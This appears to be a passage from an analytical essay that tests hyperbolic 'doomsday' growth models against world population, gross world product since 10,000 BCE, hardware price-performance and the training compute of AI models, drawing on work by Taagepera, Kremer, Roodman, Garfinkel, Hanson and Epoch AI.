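The slowdown did not show up at first in the size of the population, which reflects all past growth. In the 1960s and early 1970s the population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by the mid-1970s it was about 13% above the formula's value. Growth then fell short of the formula every year, but the population took nearly two decades to fall back to the predicted level. Serrin checked the formula when the gap was close to its widest, after the growth rate had already peaked.

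An analyst who looked at growth rates in 1987 would have seen that growth had fallen from 2.1% to 1.7% between one billion and the next, when it should have risen from 1.7% to 2.1%. The implied blow-up date had moved from 2016 to 2039, beyond the end of the range given in 1960. The milestone dates are uncertain, but a one-year error in one of them would shift the 2039 date by only four or five years. By 1999 the implied date was 60 years away, further off than it had been in 1974.

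The same data show that the relationship between population and growth has reversed. From 1970 to 2026 the population rose from about 3.7 billion to 8.3 billion, while annual growth fell from 2.1% to about 0.85%. If we still model the growth rate as a power of the population, the exponent B that fits these two points is about −1.1, compared with about +1 in the 1960 fit.

### Later fits and their dates

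Researchers have gone on fitting hyperbolic curves to world population, and the blow-up date varies widely with the years they include. Taagepera notes that André de Cailleux had spotted the hyperbolic pattern as early as 1951, and that fits published between 1958 and 1979 gave dates from 2005 to 2027. He considers even these dates too late. Using only estimates for the years 400 to 1900, he obtained

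N = 34.3 × 10⁹/(1980 − t)^0.70

which becomes infinite in 1980. The curve stays within 5% of the average estimates for most of those 1,500 years, apart from a surge in the 1200s, a shortfall around the Black Death and another surge in about 1850. It then fails within decades, giving 6.8 billion people for 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion. Taagepera concludes that the earlier fits gave later dates because they included data from after 1900, when population was already starting to fall short of the hyperbola. If he is right, the 1960 fit had already absorbed part of a slowdown without showing it.

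Johansen and Sornette's free fit to the population data put the blow-up in 2078, but they settled on 2052 ± 10 years for population, world output and stock markets together. They treated this critical time as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not of an infinite population, and suggested that the world had already entered the transition when growth peaked in 1970. The peak came about 80 years before the critical time, a gap equal to 4% of the period they studied.

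This reading makes the forecast hard to refute, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support it. The hyperbola also describes population poorly. A curve with B = 1 that passes through 3.7 billion in 1970 and becomes infinite in 2052 gives about 12 billion people for November 2026.

Sornette returned to the question with better data in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2014), which compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one and examined how the growth rate had changed over time. The paper found superexponential growth until the mid-1960s, then slower-than-exponential growth, with a tendency in the most recent decade of data to settle at an exponential rate of about 1% a year. A single curve for the whole period would have smoothed over this change. The exponential phase was short-lived, as growth has since dropped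 below 1%.

Taagepera dealt with the slowdown by changing the formula so that it could not blow up:

N = 3.83 × 10⁹/[ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

Well before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the logarithm is almost exactly (1980 − t)/22.9, and the curve matches his hyperbola. Well after 1980, the exponential term approaches zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1.28, and the population levels off at 10.2 billion. Taagepera chose the five constants using estimates up to 2010. For November 2026, the formula gives 8.1 billion, within 3% of the UN figure.

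That is a good result over 16 years, although most forecasts of a smooth, slowing series would do well over that span. The demographic projections that Taagepera listed for comparison give nearly the same number. The ceiling is less certain, and Taagepera warns that estimating an upper limit from early growth can lead to major errors. The curve also cannot represent a population that peaks and then shrinks, which is what the UN's 2024 projections show, with a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

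Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, disputes that a single hyperbola describes population growth over the past two thousand years. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, followed by a slow acceleration until about 1700. A curve fitted to these two periods would not reach infinity until 3130. Only the record from about 1700 to 2000 follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the near future, in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this with a straight-line relationship between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide over the same three centuries.

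If this account is right, the claim about past rulers is wrong. Elizabeth I died about a century before the switch in 1700, and a forecast she made from population data before the switch would have been off by more than a thousand years. However, Yakovenko chose 1700 after seeing the data, just as Taagepera chose to begin in 400, and the two choices lead to very different descriptions of the centuries before 1700.

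Yakovenko also replaces the blow-up with a peak. His formula is close to

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is a constant. Far from 2030 this is almost a hyperbola, but in 2030 it reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion, and it then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The date depends partly on this choice of formula. Yakovenko reports that blow-up dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well, but that his formula cannot then match the years that follow.

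The predicted peak already looks doubtful. Yakovenko's curve gives about 8.2 billion people for November 2026, which is within 2% of the UN figure. But it also implies that the population should by then be growing by only about 25 million a year, whereas the UN projects an increase of about 70 million. As with the 1960 formula, the level is close and the growth rate is wrong. (The World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly below the UN's, but by far too little to explain the difference in growth.)

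### Why the acceleration ended

Population growth slowed because people began to have fewer children, part of a wider pattern that demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates stay high, so the gap between births and deaths widens and growth accelerates. Birth rates then fall too, and the gap closes. James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*, puts the current average at about 2.2 children per woman, close to the roughly 2.1 needed to replace each generation.

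The first half of the transition fits the mechanism that von Foerster and colleagues proposed, since better technology and organisation did protect people from hazards. But falling death rates can raise growth only so far. Around 1960 the world had about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, growth could not have exceeded 3.5% a year without a higher birth rate. The formula predicts faster growth than that from about 1998. Anyone who checked birth and death rates in 1960 could therefore have seen that the curve would fail before the end of the century unless the birth rate rose.

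Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did not, but the paper discussed lower birth rates at length. It called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. The paper described this as extraordinarily difficult, and the proposals it mentioned included laws and heavy taxes on larger families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a joke about extrapolating from a fixed model and partly as a call to act on population growth. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, also reads it as an argument for deliberately reducing births.

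The world's birth rate then fell, as they had wanted. It is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). The fall resulted mostly from the decisions of individual families, although some governments, most notably China's, imposed limits.

Nobody could have found the coming slowdown by fitting a curve to the population totals available in 1960, because growth was still speeding up. Birth records, however, showed that fertility had already fallen in many industrialised countries, in some of them since the nineteenth century, and demographers had described this transition before von Foerster wrote. They could not have known how quickly it would spread to the rest of the world, but they had evidence of a process that could end the acceleration.

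This was part of a longer disagreement about method. Demographers build projections from birth and death rates for each age group and region. Johansen and Sornette defended the use of world totals by comparing a population to a material under stress. They argued that the combined sound of all the cracking predicts when the material will break much better than detailed study of single cracks does. The comparison works badly for population because the total responds slowly to a change in births. After decades of high fertility, a population contains many young people who go on to have children, so it keeps growing long after family size has fallen. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that world fertility is probably already below replacement, while in the UN projection cited by James it falls below replacement around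 2050. Even if the earlier date is right, the total is still rising by tens of millions of people a year.

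## World output since 10,000 BCE

Population growth slowed when people began to have fewer children, but output per person can keep rising while families shrink. World output therefore offers a second test of hyperbolic growth. In the series Roodman compiled, gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). The first doubling took more than 6,000 years, and the latest took 19 years.

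### Kremer's model of population and technology

Much of the later work on this acceleration builds on the model in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The model assumes that technology limits population. Output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is the population. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less output than the last.

Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). When better technology lifts income above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level. This happens once p^(1−α) has risen in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

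Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use every invention. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

This is the growth equation with B = 1, a value that follows from the simplest assumptions about research. In Kremer's more general version, technology improves by an amount proportional to p^ψ·A^φ, and B equals ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). If each invention adds a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, ψ is 1 and φ is 0. B then falls to two thirds if land's share of output, 1−α, is one third. The loop still produces a blow-up, but the growth rate rises less than in proportion to population.

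Kremer tested the model by comparing world population with its subsequent growth over 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, and the result barely changed when he dropped the data from before 200 BCE. His direct estimates of B ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the two after 1970.

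A regression of this kind can show that growth sped up as population rose, but it provides little evidence about the cause. Kremer therefore looked for regions where population could have affected technology independently of other regions. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further.

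By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and fire-making, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the chance that these five regions would rank in the same order by technology as by size would be 1 in 120.

This comparison provides evidence about the loop itself, which a single world series cannot, but the evidence is limited because it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Kremer also needed an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one in his regression to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500.

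Kremer's full model can explain both the acceleration and why it ends, without predicting an infinite population. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces it and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children and population growth falls. If φ is below 1 and population growth then settles at a constant positive rate, technology grows exponentially.

### Where the output figures come from

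Most of what economists know about world output before the nineteenth century comes from Angus Maddison, who estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and various later dates. Roodman multiplied these figures by population estimates. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied a population of 4 million by Maddison's subsistence income of $400 a year. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population.

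In the resulting series, income per person rises only from $400 to $625 in the 11,500 years before 1500, while population rises more than a hundredfold, so early output growth is almost entirely population growth. The population figures rely heavily on one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. Kremer and Roodman both used it for the period from 10,000 BCE, and Maddison drew on it heavily for his pre-1500 estimates, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document for the book *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones wrote that they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky.

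The main alternative is the series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998). De Long took Kremer's population figures and estimated income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long assumed the same relationship held in earlier periods. He also multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that nobody could have bought in 1800.

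The two methods can give opposite directions of change. Between the years 1 and 1000, average income falls slightly in Maddison's figures, from $467 to $453, but rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's method. Neither series provides an independent check on the early population figures. De Long noted that the published population estimates are close together, but warned that "this does not mean that the estimates are correct".

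### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's regression treats growth in each period as a formula plus a separate error. In reality, a plague or an invention changes the level from which all later growth starts. Roodman built this into the growth equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)dW

Y is GWP. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the growth equation, in which the world reinvests part of its output in people, capital and knowledge. The term δ·Y allows for depreciation, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills, so δ is normally negative. In the last term, dW is a new random shock at every instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y and therefore how fast output grows afterward.

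Simulated histories that start from the same point can turn out very differently. Roodman ran 20 of them from 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one, and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. He suggests imagining that in the early one, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner.

As in the basic growth equation, Y becomes infinite when x = Y^(−B) reaches zero, but the shocks make x fluctuate as it falls. In Roodman's preferred estimates, with Y in billions of dollars, x was 0.00206 in 2019 and falls by an average of 0.0000724 a year. At that rate, x would reach zero after about 28 years, in 2047.

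To fit the model, Roodman chose the parameters that make the observations most probable, given that each one grows out of the one before. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half the simulated paths from 2019 blow up by 2047, and the 95% range for this median date is 16 years either side. In the fitted model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The estimates depend on which data he included:

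| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Median blow-up date | Standard error of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

Switching between annual and ten-yearly data moves the date by 19 or 26 years. Roodman prefers ten-yearly data because annual figures contain business cycles. A boom followed by a slump looks like slower growth at a higher level of output, which would lower the estimate of B. He also prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because the earlier figures are especially conjectural and language, which probably changed how ideas spread, emerged only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

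Roodman also tested whether so few observations were enough to estimate B reliably. He generated 10,000 artificial histories with B set at 0.552 and sampled each at 36 points, spaced like the real ones. Where his method produced an estimate, the estimates were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Estimates from a regression like Kremer's were 0.019 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136.

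Three dozen points can be enough here because B measures how the growth rate changes with the level of output, and the points cover a wide range of growth rates, from an average of about 0.04% a year before the year 1 to about 3.5% in the 2010s. A series from a few years of AI progress covers a much smaller change in growth rates. Roodman generated the artificial histories from the same model he fitted to them, and he added no measurement error. The test therefore shows how precise the method is if the model is right and the data are accurate.

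Roodman's comparison with exponential growth has a similar limit. The data clearly do not fit a single exponential from 10,000 BCE to 2019, but this does not rule out exponential growth whose rate jumped once or twice.

### How the model fares on later data

Roodman also fitted the model to De Long's series, which ends in 2000, to test whether the method of estimating early incomes matters. For comparison, he ended his own series in the same year, which gave a median blow-up date of 2031, with B at 0.595. De Long's series gave 2022, a date that has passed without an explosion in output. Extending Roodman's series to 2019 moved its date to 2047, so the projected blow-up was still 28 years away, compared with 31 years in 2000.

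The growth rates explain why the date moved. The table compares actual growth since 1950, taken from Roodman's series up to 2019, with the typical growth that his preferred estimates imply from the same starting level.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year under Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
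| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 2019–2026 | about 3% | 7.3% |

As with population in the 1970s, output was growing faster than the formula implied shortly before it began to fall short. The fitted growth rate depends only on the level of output, so it rises as output rises, even if actual growth hasn't sped up. Keeping B at 0.55 but using the actual growth rate of 3.5% would put the blow-up 1/(0.55 × 0.035), or about 52 years, after 2019, in about 2071.

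To measure the misfit, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the range the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, they rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960. He also ran a stricter out-of-sample test, fitting the model only to earlier data before predicting each point. In that test, three consecutive observations from the nineteenth-century growth spurt were above the 90th percentile, and the four observations from 1990 on were all low.

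The decline has continued since 2019. On his preferred estimates, growth was at about the 90th percentile of simulated paths in the 1960s, about the 25th in the 2010s, and about the 15th from 2019 to 2026. Roughly one simulated path in seven grew as slowly as the world did over that last period.

Taken alone, slow growth since 2019 is therefore weak evidence against the model. But it is consistent with the model only because the model's shocks are very large. At the 2019 level of output, a typical shock over one year changes growth by about ten percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth stayed between −1% and 7.5% from 1950 to 2019. He chose the form of the shock term partly to keep the mathematics tractable, and he warned that this might misstate how random economic history is. The long fall in the percentiles is stronger evidence against the model than any single period, because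 independent shocks should not produce such a pattern.

### Steady growth in the leading economies

World growth since 1950 includes a temporary boost from countries such as Japan and China catching up with richer ones. Once they have caught up, income per person can keep rising only if the leading economies keep growing. Roodman notes that US income per person has grown at a remarkably steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World output rose about a hundredfold over the same period. With B at 0.55, that increase would multiply the growth rate of world output by more than 12.

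Growth was less steady in France, which Roodman used to represent the leading economies over the longer term, but the outcome was similar. Income per person grew by 1.0% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.4% from 1870 to 1913, 3.9% during the recovery from 1950 to 1973, and 1.3% from 1973 to 2019.

Economists have no simple explanation for this steadiness. The economist Charles Jones proposes that steady population growth drives it by supplying ever more researchers. Roodman objects that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed. He therefore does not rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary departure from accelerating growth.

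Another explanation is that new ideas are becoming harder to find, so the world needs ever more research to keep growth constant. Whether this prevents a blow-up depends on how the other inputs to production behave. Roodman analyses an economy that invests output in research, and technology improves at a rate proportional to Y·A^(1−β). As in the models of AI research, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the other inputs that grow with output have a combined share θ in production, the condition for explosive growth is approximately

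1/β + θ > 1

In Roodman's example, labour, capital and human capital each have a share of 0.3, and natural resources make up the rest. If the first three grow with output, θ is 0.9 and growth is explosive for any β below 10. US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a β of about 4, so growth would still be explosive even though ideas are getting harder to find. But if population stops rising with output as societies get richer, labour no longer counts towards θ, which falls to 0.6. Growth is then explosive only if β is below 2.5, so it would not be explosive with a β of 4.

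The demographic transition moved the world towards the case where rising output does not add labour. This may be why output has not followed the hyperbola. AI that could do people's work would let the world turn output into labour again, so the acceleration could resume. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

Some economists doubt that productivity growth has been exponential even over short periods. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods, and also in professional forecasts.

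In the growth equation, constant increments correspond to B = −1, so the growth rate falls as productivity rises. Philippon accounts for the long-run acceleration by allowing the increments to become larger at a few dates, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity is only one part of total output, so his finding does not directly contradict Roodman's estimate for GWP. It does suggest that an important part of growth sped up in steps and slowed between them.

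### Doubts about the ancient data

The most detailed challenge to the hyperbolic account is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which appeared shortly after Roodman's work. Garfinkel examined the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

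His main objection is that much of the ancient data is guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had argued that random errors would hide the relationship between population and growth, not create it. That argument doesn't cover errors that follow from an author's assumptions about how population must have grown. (Kremer considered this possibility, but thought McEvedy and Jones had a different pattern in mind, with bursts of growth after major inventions.)

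The evidence for acceleration before 1600 depends heavily on one number, the population in the year 1. Kremer put population growth at 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. The table shows how both rates change if his figure for the year 1 is too low and the others are right.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1600 |
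|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.047% |
| 340 million | 0.044% | 0.029% |

If the true figure was above about 277 million, growth slowed after the year 1. An error that large is realistic, since the historical database from which Roodman took his measure of uncertainty gives a range of plus or minus 75% for that year, or up to almost 300 million.

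Roodman tested how sensitive his results were to such errors by lowering all the GWP figures according to their uncertainty, then raising them all. The median date moved only to 2050 in the first test and 2043 in the second. But each test shifted all the ancient figures in the same direction, which largely preserved the pattern of growth between them. An error in the figure for the year 1 alone could change that pattern much more.

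Garfinkel also examined recent archaeological datasets and found that the best-grounded evidence was, if anything, weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He questioned Kremer's theory as well, because estimating one of its key parameters from more recent data can remove the prediction of hyperbolic growth, and because the history of agriculture suggests that the theory overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

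### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel's alternative is that growth was slow for millennia and then rose once, to a much higher rate, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks this fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does. In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that errors in the population figures for the year 1 could account for all of the apparent acceleration before 1500, but he disagreed with Garfinkel about what follows from this.

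Christiano argued that throwing out the unreliable figures also removes evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in the Middle Ages was slower than a smooth curve would predict. The remaining data show a long-run increase in growth and a clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. He compared Roodman's model with a series of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. The three exponentials need more parameters, so they should fit better, but he thought they fitted the period after 1500 very badly.

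Roodman's figures support him on that period. Output grew by about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 4.8% from 1950 to 1973, so no constant rate could describe all five centuries.

But Garfinkel's transition could have taken several centuries, so a gradual rise after 1500 does not rule it out. World output grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 1973 to 2019, which is easier to explain if a transition had ended than if output was following a hyperbola toward its blow-up. The number of parameters doesn't settle the matter either. Another participant in the discussion found the argument for the simpler model only mildly compelling, since knowledge of how industries and technologies develop might outweigh a difference in simplicity.

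Garfinkel and Roodman disagree partly because they test different hypotheses. Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman tests whether B exceeds 0, because any positive value implies infinite output in finite time if the equation continues to hold. His estimate of 0.55 is about 11 standard errors above 0 and 9 below 1. Evidence against exact proportionality therefore doesn't refute his model, although a one-off jump in growth could also produce a positive estimate of B.

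Robin Hanson offers a third interpretation in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998). He used De Long's series, with revised figures for prehistoric population, and found that a sum of four exponentials fits two million years of world output well. So does a more flexible combination of three modes, for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. In a sum of independent exponentials, no mode needs to cause the next.

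Over long periods, these jumps are hard to tell apart from a hyperbola. If growth becomes 100 times faster each time output rises by a factor of 300, the average B is ln 100/ln 300, or about 0.8, which is between Roodman's estimate and Kremer's. If new modes kept arriving in the same pattern, each would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman also notes that an endless series of such revolutions would end in a singularity, as a hyperbola does.

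The two interpretations imply different growth over the next few decades. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be well above 3%. Under Hanson's interpretation, it stays roughly steady until a new growth mode becomes large enough to noticeably affect world output. He tentatively suggests that such a mode might appear within the next century, with output doubling in days. His suggestion is based on only two earlier transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

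Recent growth fits Hanson's account better, but not perfectly. The growth rate of a sum of exponentials can only rise, so the model does not explain why growth slowed after 1973. Christiano observed that the slowdown is surprising under a series of exponentials too.

The exchange does not undermine the evidence that growth accelerated over the long run. Even large errors in the ancient figures could not turn growth of a few hundredths of a percent a year into anything close to 3%. But the exchange does not establish whether the growth rate rose smoothly with the size of the economy or in a few jumps, because the data are weakest in the period that would distinguish the two. Until that is known, B describes the average of the past and is a poor guide to the date of any future explosion.

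### Infinity as a sign of instability

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could depart sharply from its present path in either direction. He does not read it as a forecast. Innovations take time to spread, and real growth happens in finite steps, so output could become enormous but not infinite.

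He illustrates this with two simulated economies that have several inputs. Both started with the same population, but one had 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and human capital, and the other had 0.03107. The first stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty.

In another run, Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that production uses up. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. Output soared until it exhausted the resources, then collapsed towards zero. Roodman hopes that this outcome is unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short. The run shows that a model can reproduce the historical acceleration without reaching infinity, so the absurdity of infinite output does not rule out every model of accelerating growth.

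This instability, like Johansen and Sornette's change of regime, is harder to test than a blow-up date. It implies that steady growth should not last indefinitely, but each further decade of growth at about 3% is only weak evidence against it, because Roodman allows that the current steady growth could be a pause of a century or more.

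## Computing power and investment in AI

Records of the inputs to AI are much better than records of ancient economic output, but most cover only a short period. This section examines the computing performance that a dollar buys, the computing power that developers use to train leading models, and the money that companies spend on AI and earn from it.

### Hardware performance per dollar

In the usual form of Moore's law, computing performance doubles about every two years, which is exponential growth. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that the long-run trend was faster than exponential. He plotted the calculations per second that a dollar could buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and the points curved upward on a logarithmic scale. He called this a double exponential, "meaning that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially".

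Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six series covering storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each measured both in physical terms and per dollar. Five series begin in the nineteenth century, and all six include only record-setting results. Earlier researchers had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. Nagy and colleagues found that the trends were not straight and that neighbouring errors were correlated. They therefore estimated the scale effect B from the data and let the correlation between errors weaken as the years between them increased. B was significantly above zero in all six series, so they rejected exponential growth.

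In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at the blow-up date. Nagy and colleagues extended these lines to get a date for each series, but the errors were much too large for the dates to be useful. They also tried two curves that never blow up, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at the best-fitting date. By BIC, the pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the curves, although their forecasts diverged widely.

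Nagy and colleagues also derived a hyperbola that involves no feedback. Suppose an innovation needs many components and arrives when the last of them is ready. If the last component must be ready by some date, the probability that the innovation has arrived rises to 1 by that date. They assume that the technology's cost is the negative logarithm of this probability, so on that date cost falls to zero and performance per dollar becomes infinite. The assumption about cost is debatable, but the derivation shows that a hyperbolic trend can arise without a feedback loop.

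Hardware still has plausible feedback loops. The investor Steve Jurvetson points out in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that engineers use computers to design and manufacture better ones. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Sales could therefore create another loop, in which cheaper chips attract buyers and the extra production makes chips cheaper still. But Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs almost equally well, because production tended to grow exponentially. Cost data alone therefore can't show whether production drives progress.

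Progress on other measures of computing has slowed. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Memory chip capacity doubled every 18 months for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once in the four years from 2006 to 2010. Hard-drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011.

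*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats each technology as improving at its own constant rate over the long term. This is compatible with the 2011 result if later technologies improved faster than earlier ones, because the six series cover successive technologies, such as punch cards, magnetic tape and disks.

The growth rate of performance per dollar has both risen and fallen. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that performance per dollar improved by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. The rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% from 1980. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 49% a year since 2023. The two measures differ, but if Kurzweil's acceleration had continued, growth should now be well above 80%.

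Even the 49% figure averages over a single jump. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One change of chip generation isn't enough to tell whether growth is speeding up.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that Kurzweil's curve still held in 2023. But a chart that begins in 1900 can't test recent growth very sensitively. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year for twenty years instead of 80%, it would end up 44 times lower. That difference would be hard to see on the chart, because at Nordhaus's average rate performance per dollar would have risen by a factor of about 6 quadrillion since 1940.

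### The training compute of leading models

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast".

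The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a later analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the trend had continued, compute would have grown roughly 500-fold over those two and a half years. Lyzhov put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years.

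Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952 and described three eras. Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. Growth then sped up with the arrival of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, large companies also trained a separate group of models with about 100 times as much compute as the rest.

Epoch AI later estimated growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. The November 2026 update of its dashboard gives 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. The table converts these rates to doubling times.

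| Sample | Period | Doubling time in months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| 15 large systems (the 2018 estimate) | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | not given |
| 72 milestone systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| 16 large-scale milestone systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |
| AI models | from 2010 | 5.6 | not given |
| Leading language models | from 2020 | 5.2 | 4.6–6.0 |

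Sevilla and colleagues think the 3.4-month figure came from fitting one trend to a small sample that contained two trends. A rough calculation supports this. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. Over the same 62 months, a steady doubling time of 5.7 months gives 10.9 doublings, and a single jump to models 100 times larger adds 6.6. The total is 17.5 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. A one-off jump in size could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the 3.4-month and 5.7-month figures.

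The division into groups is a judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Their other estimates do not depend on this distinction. For all models together, the doubling time was 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022, and the ranges for the two periods overlap widely.

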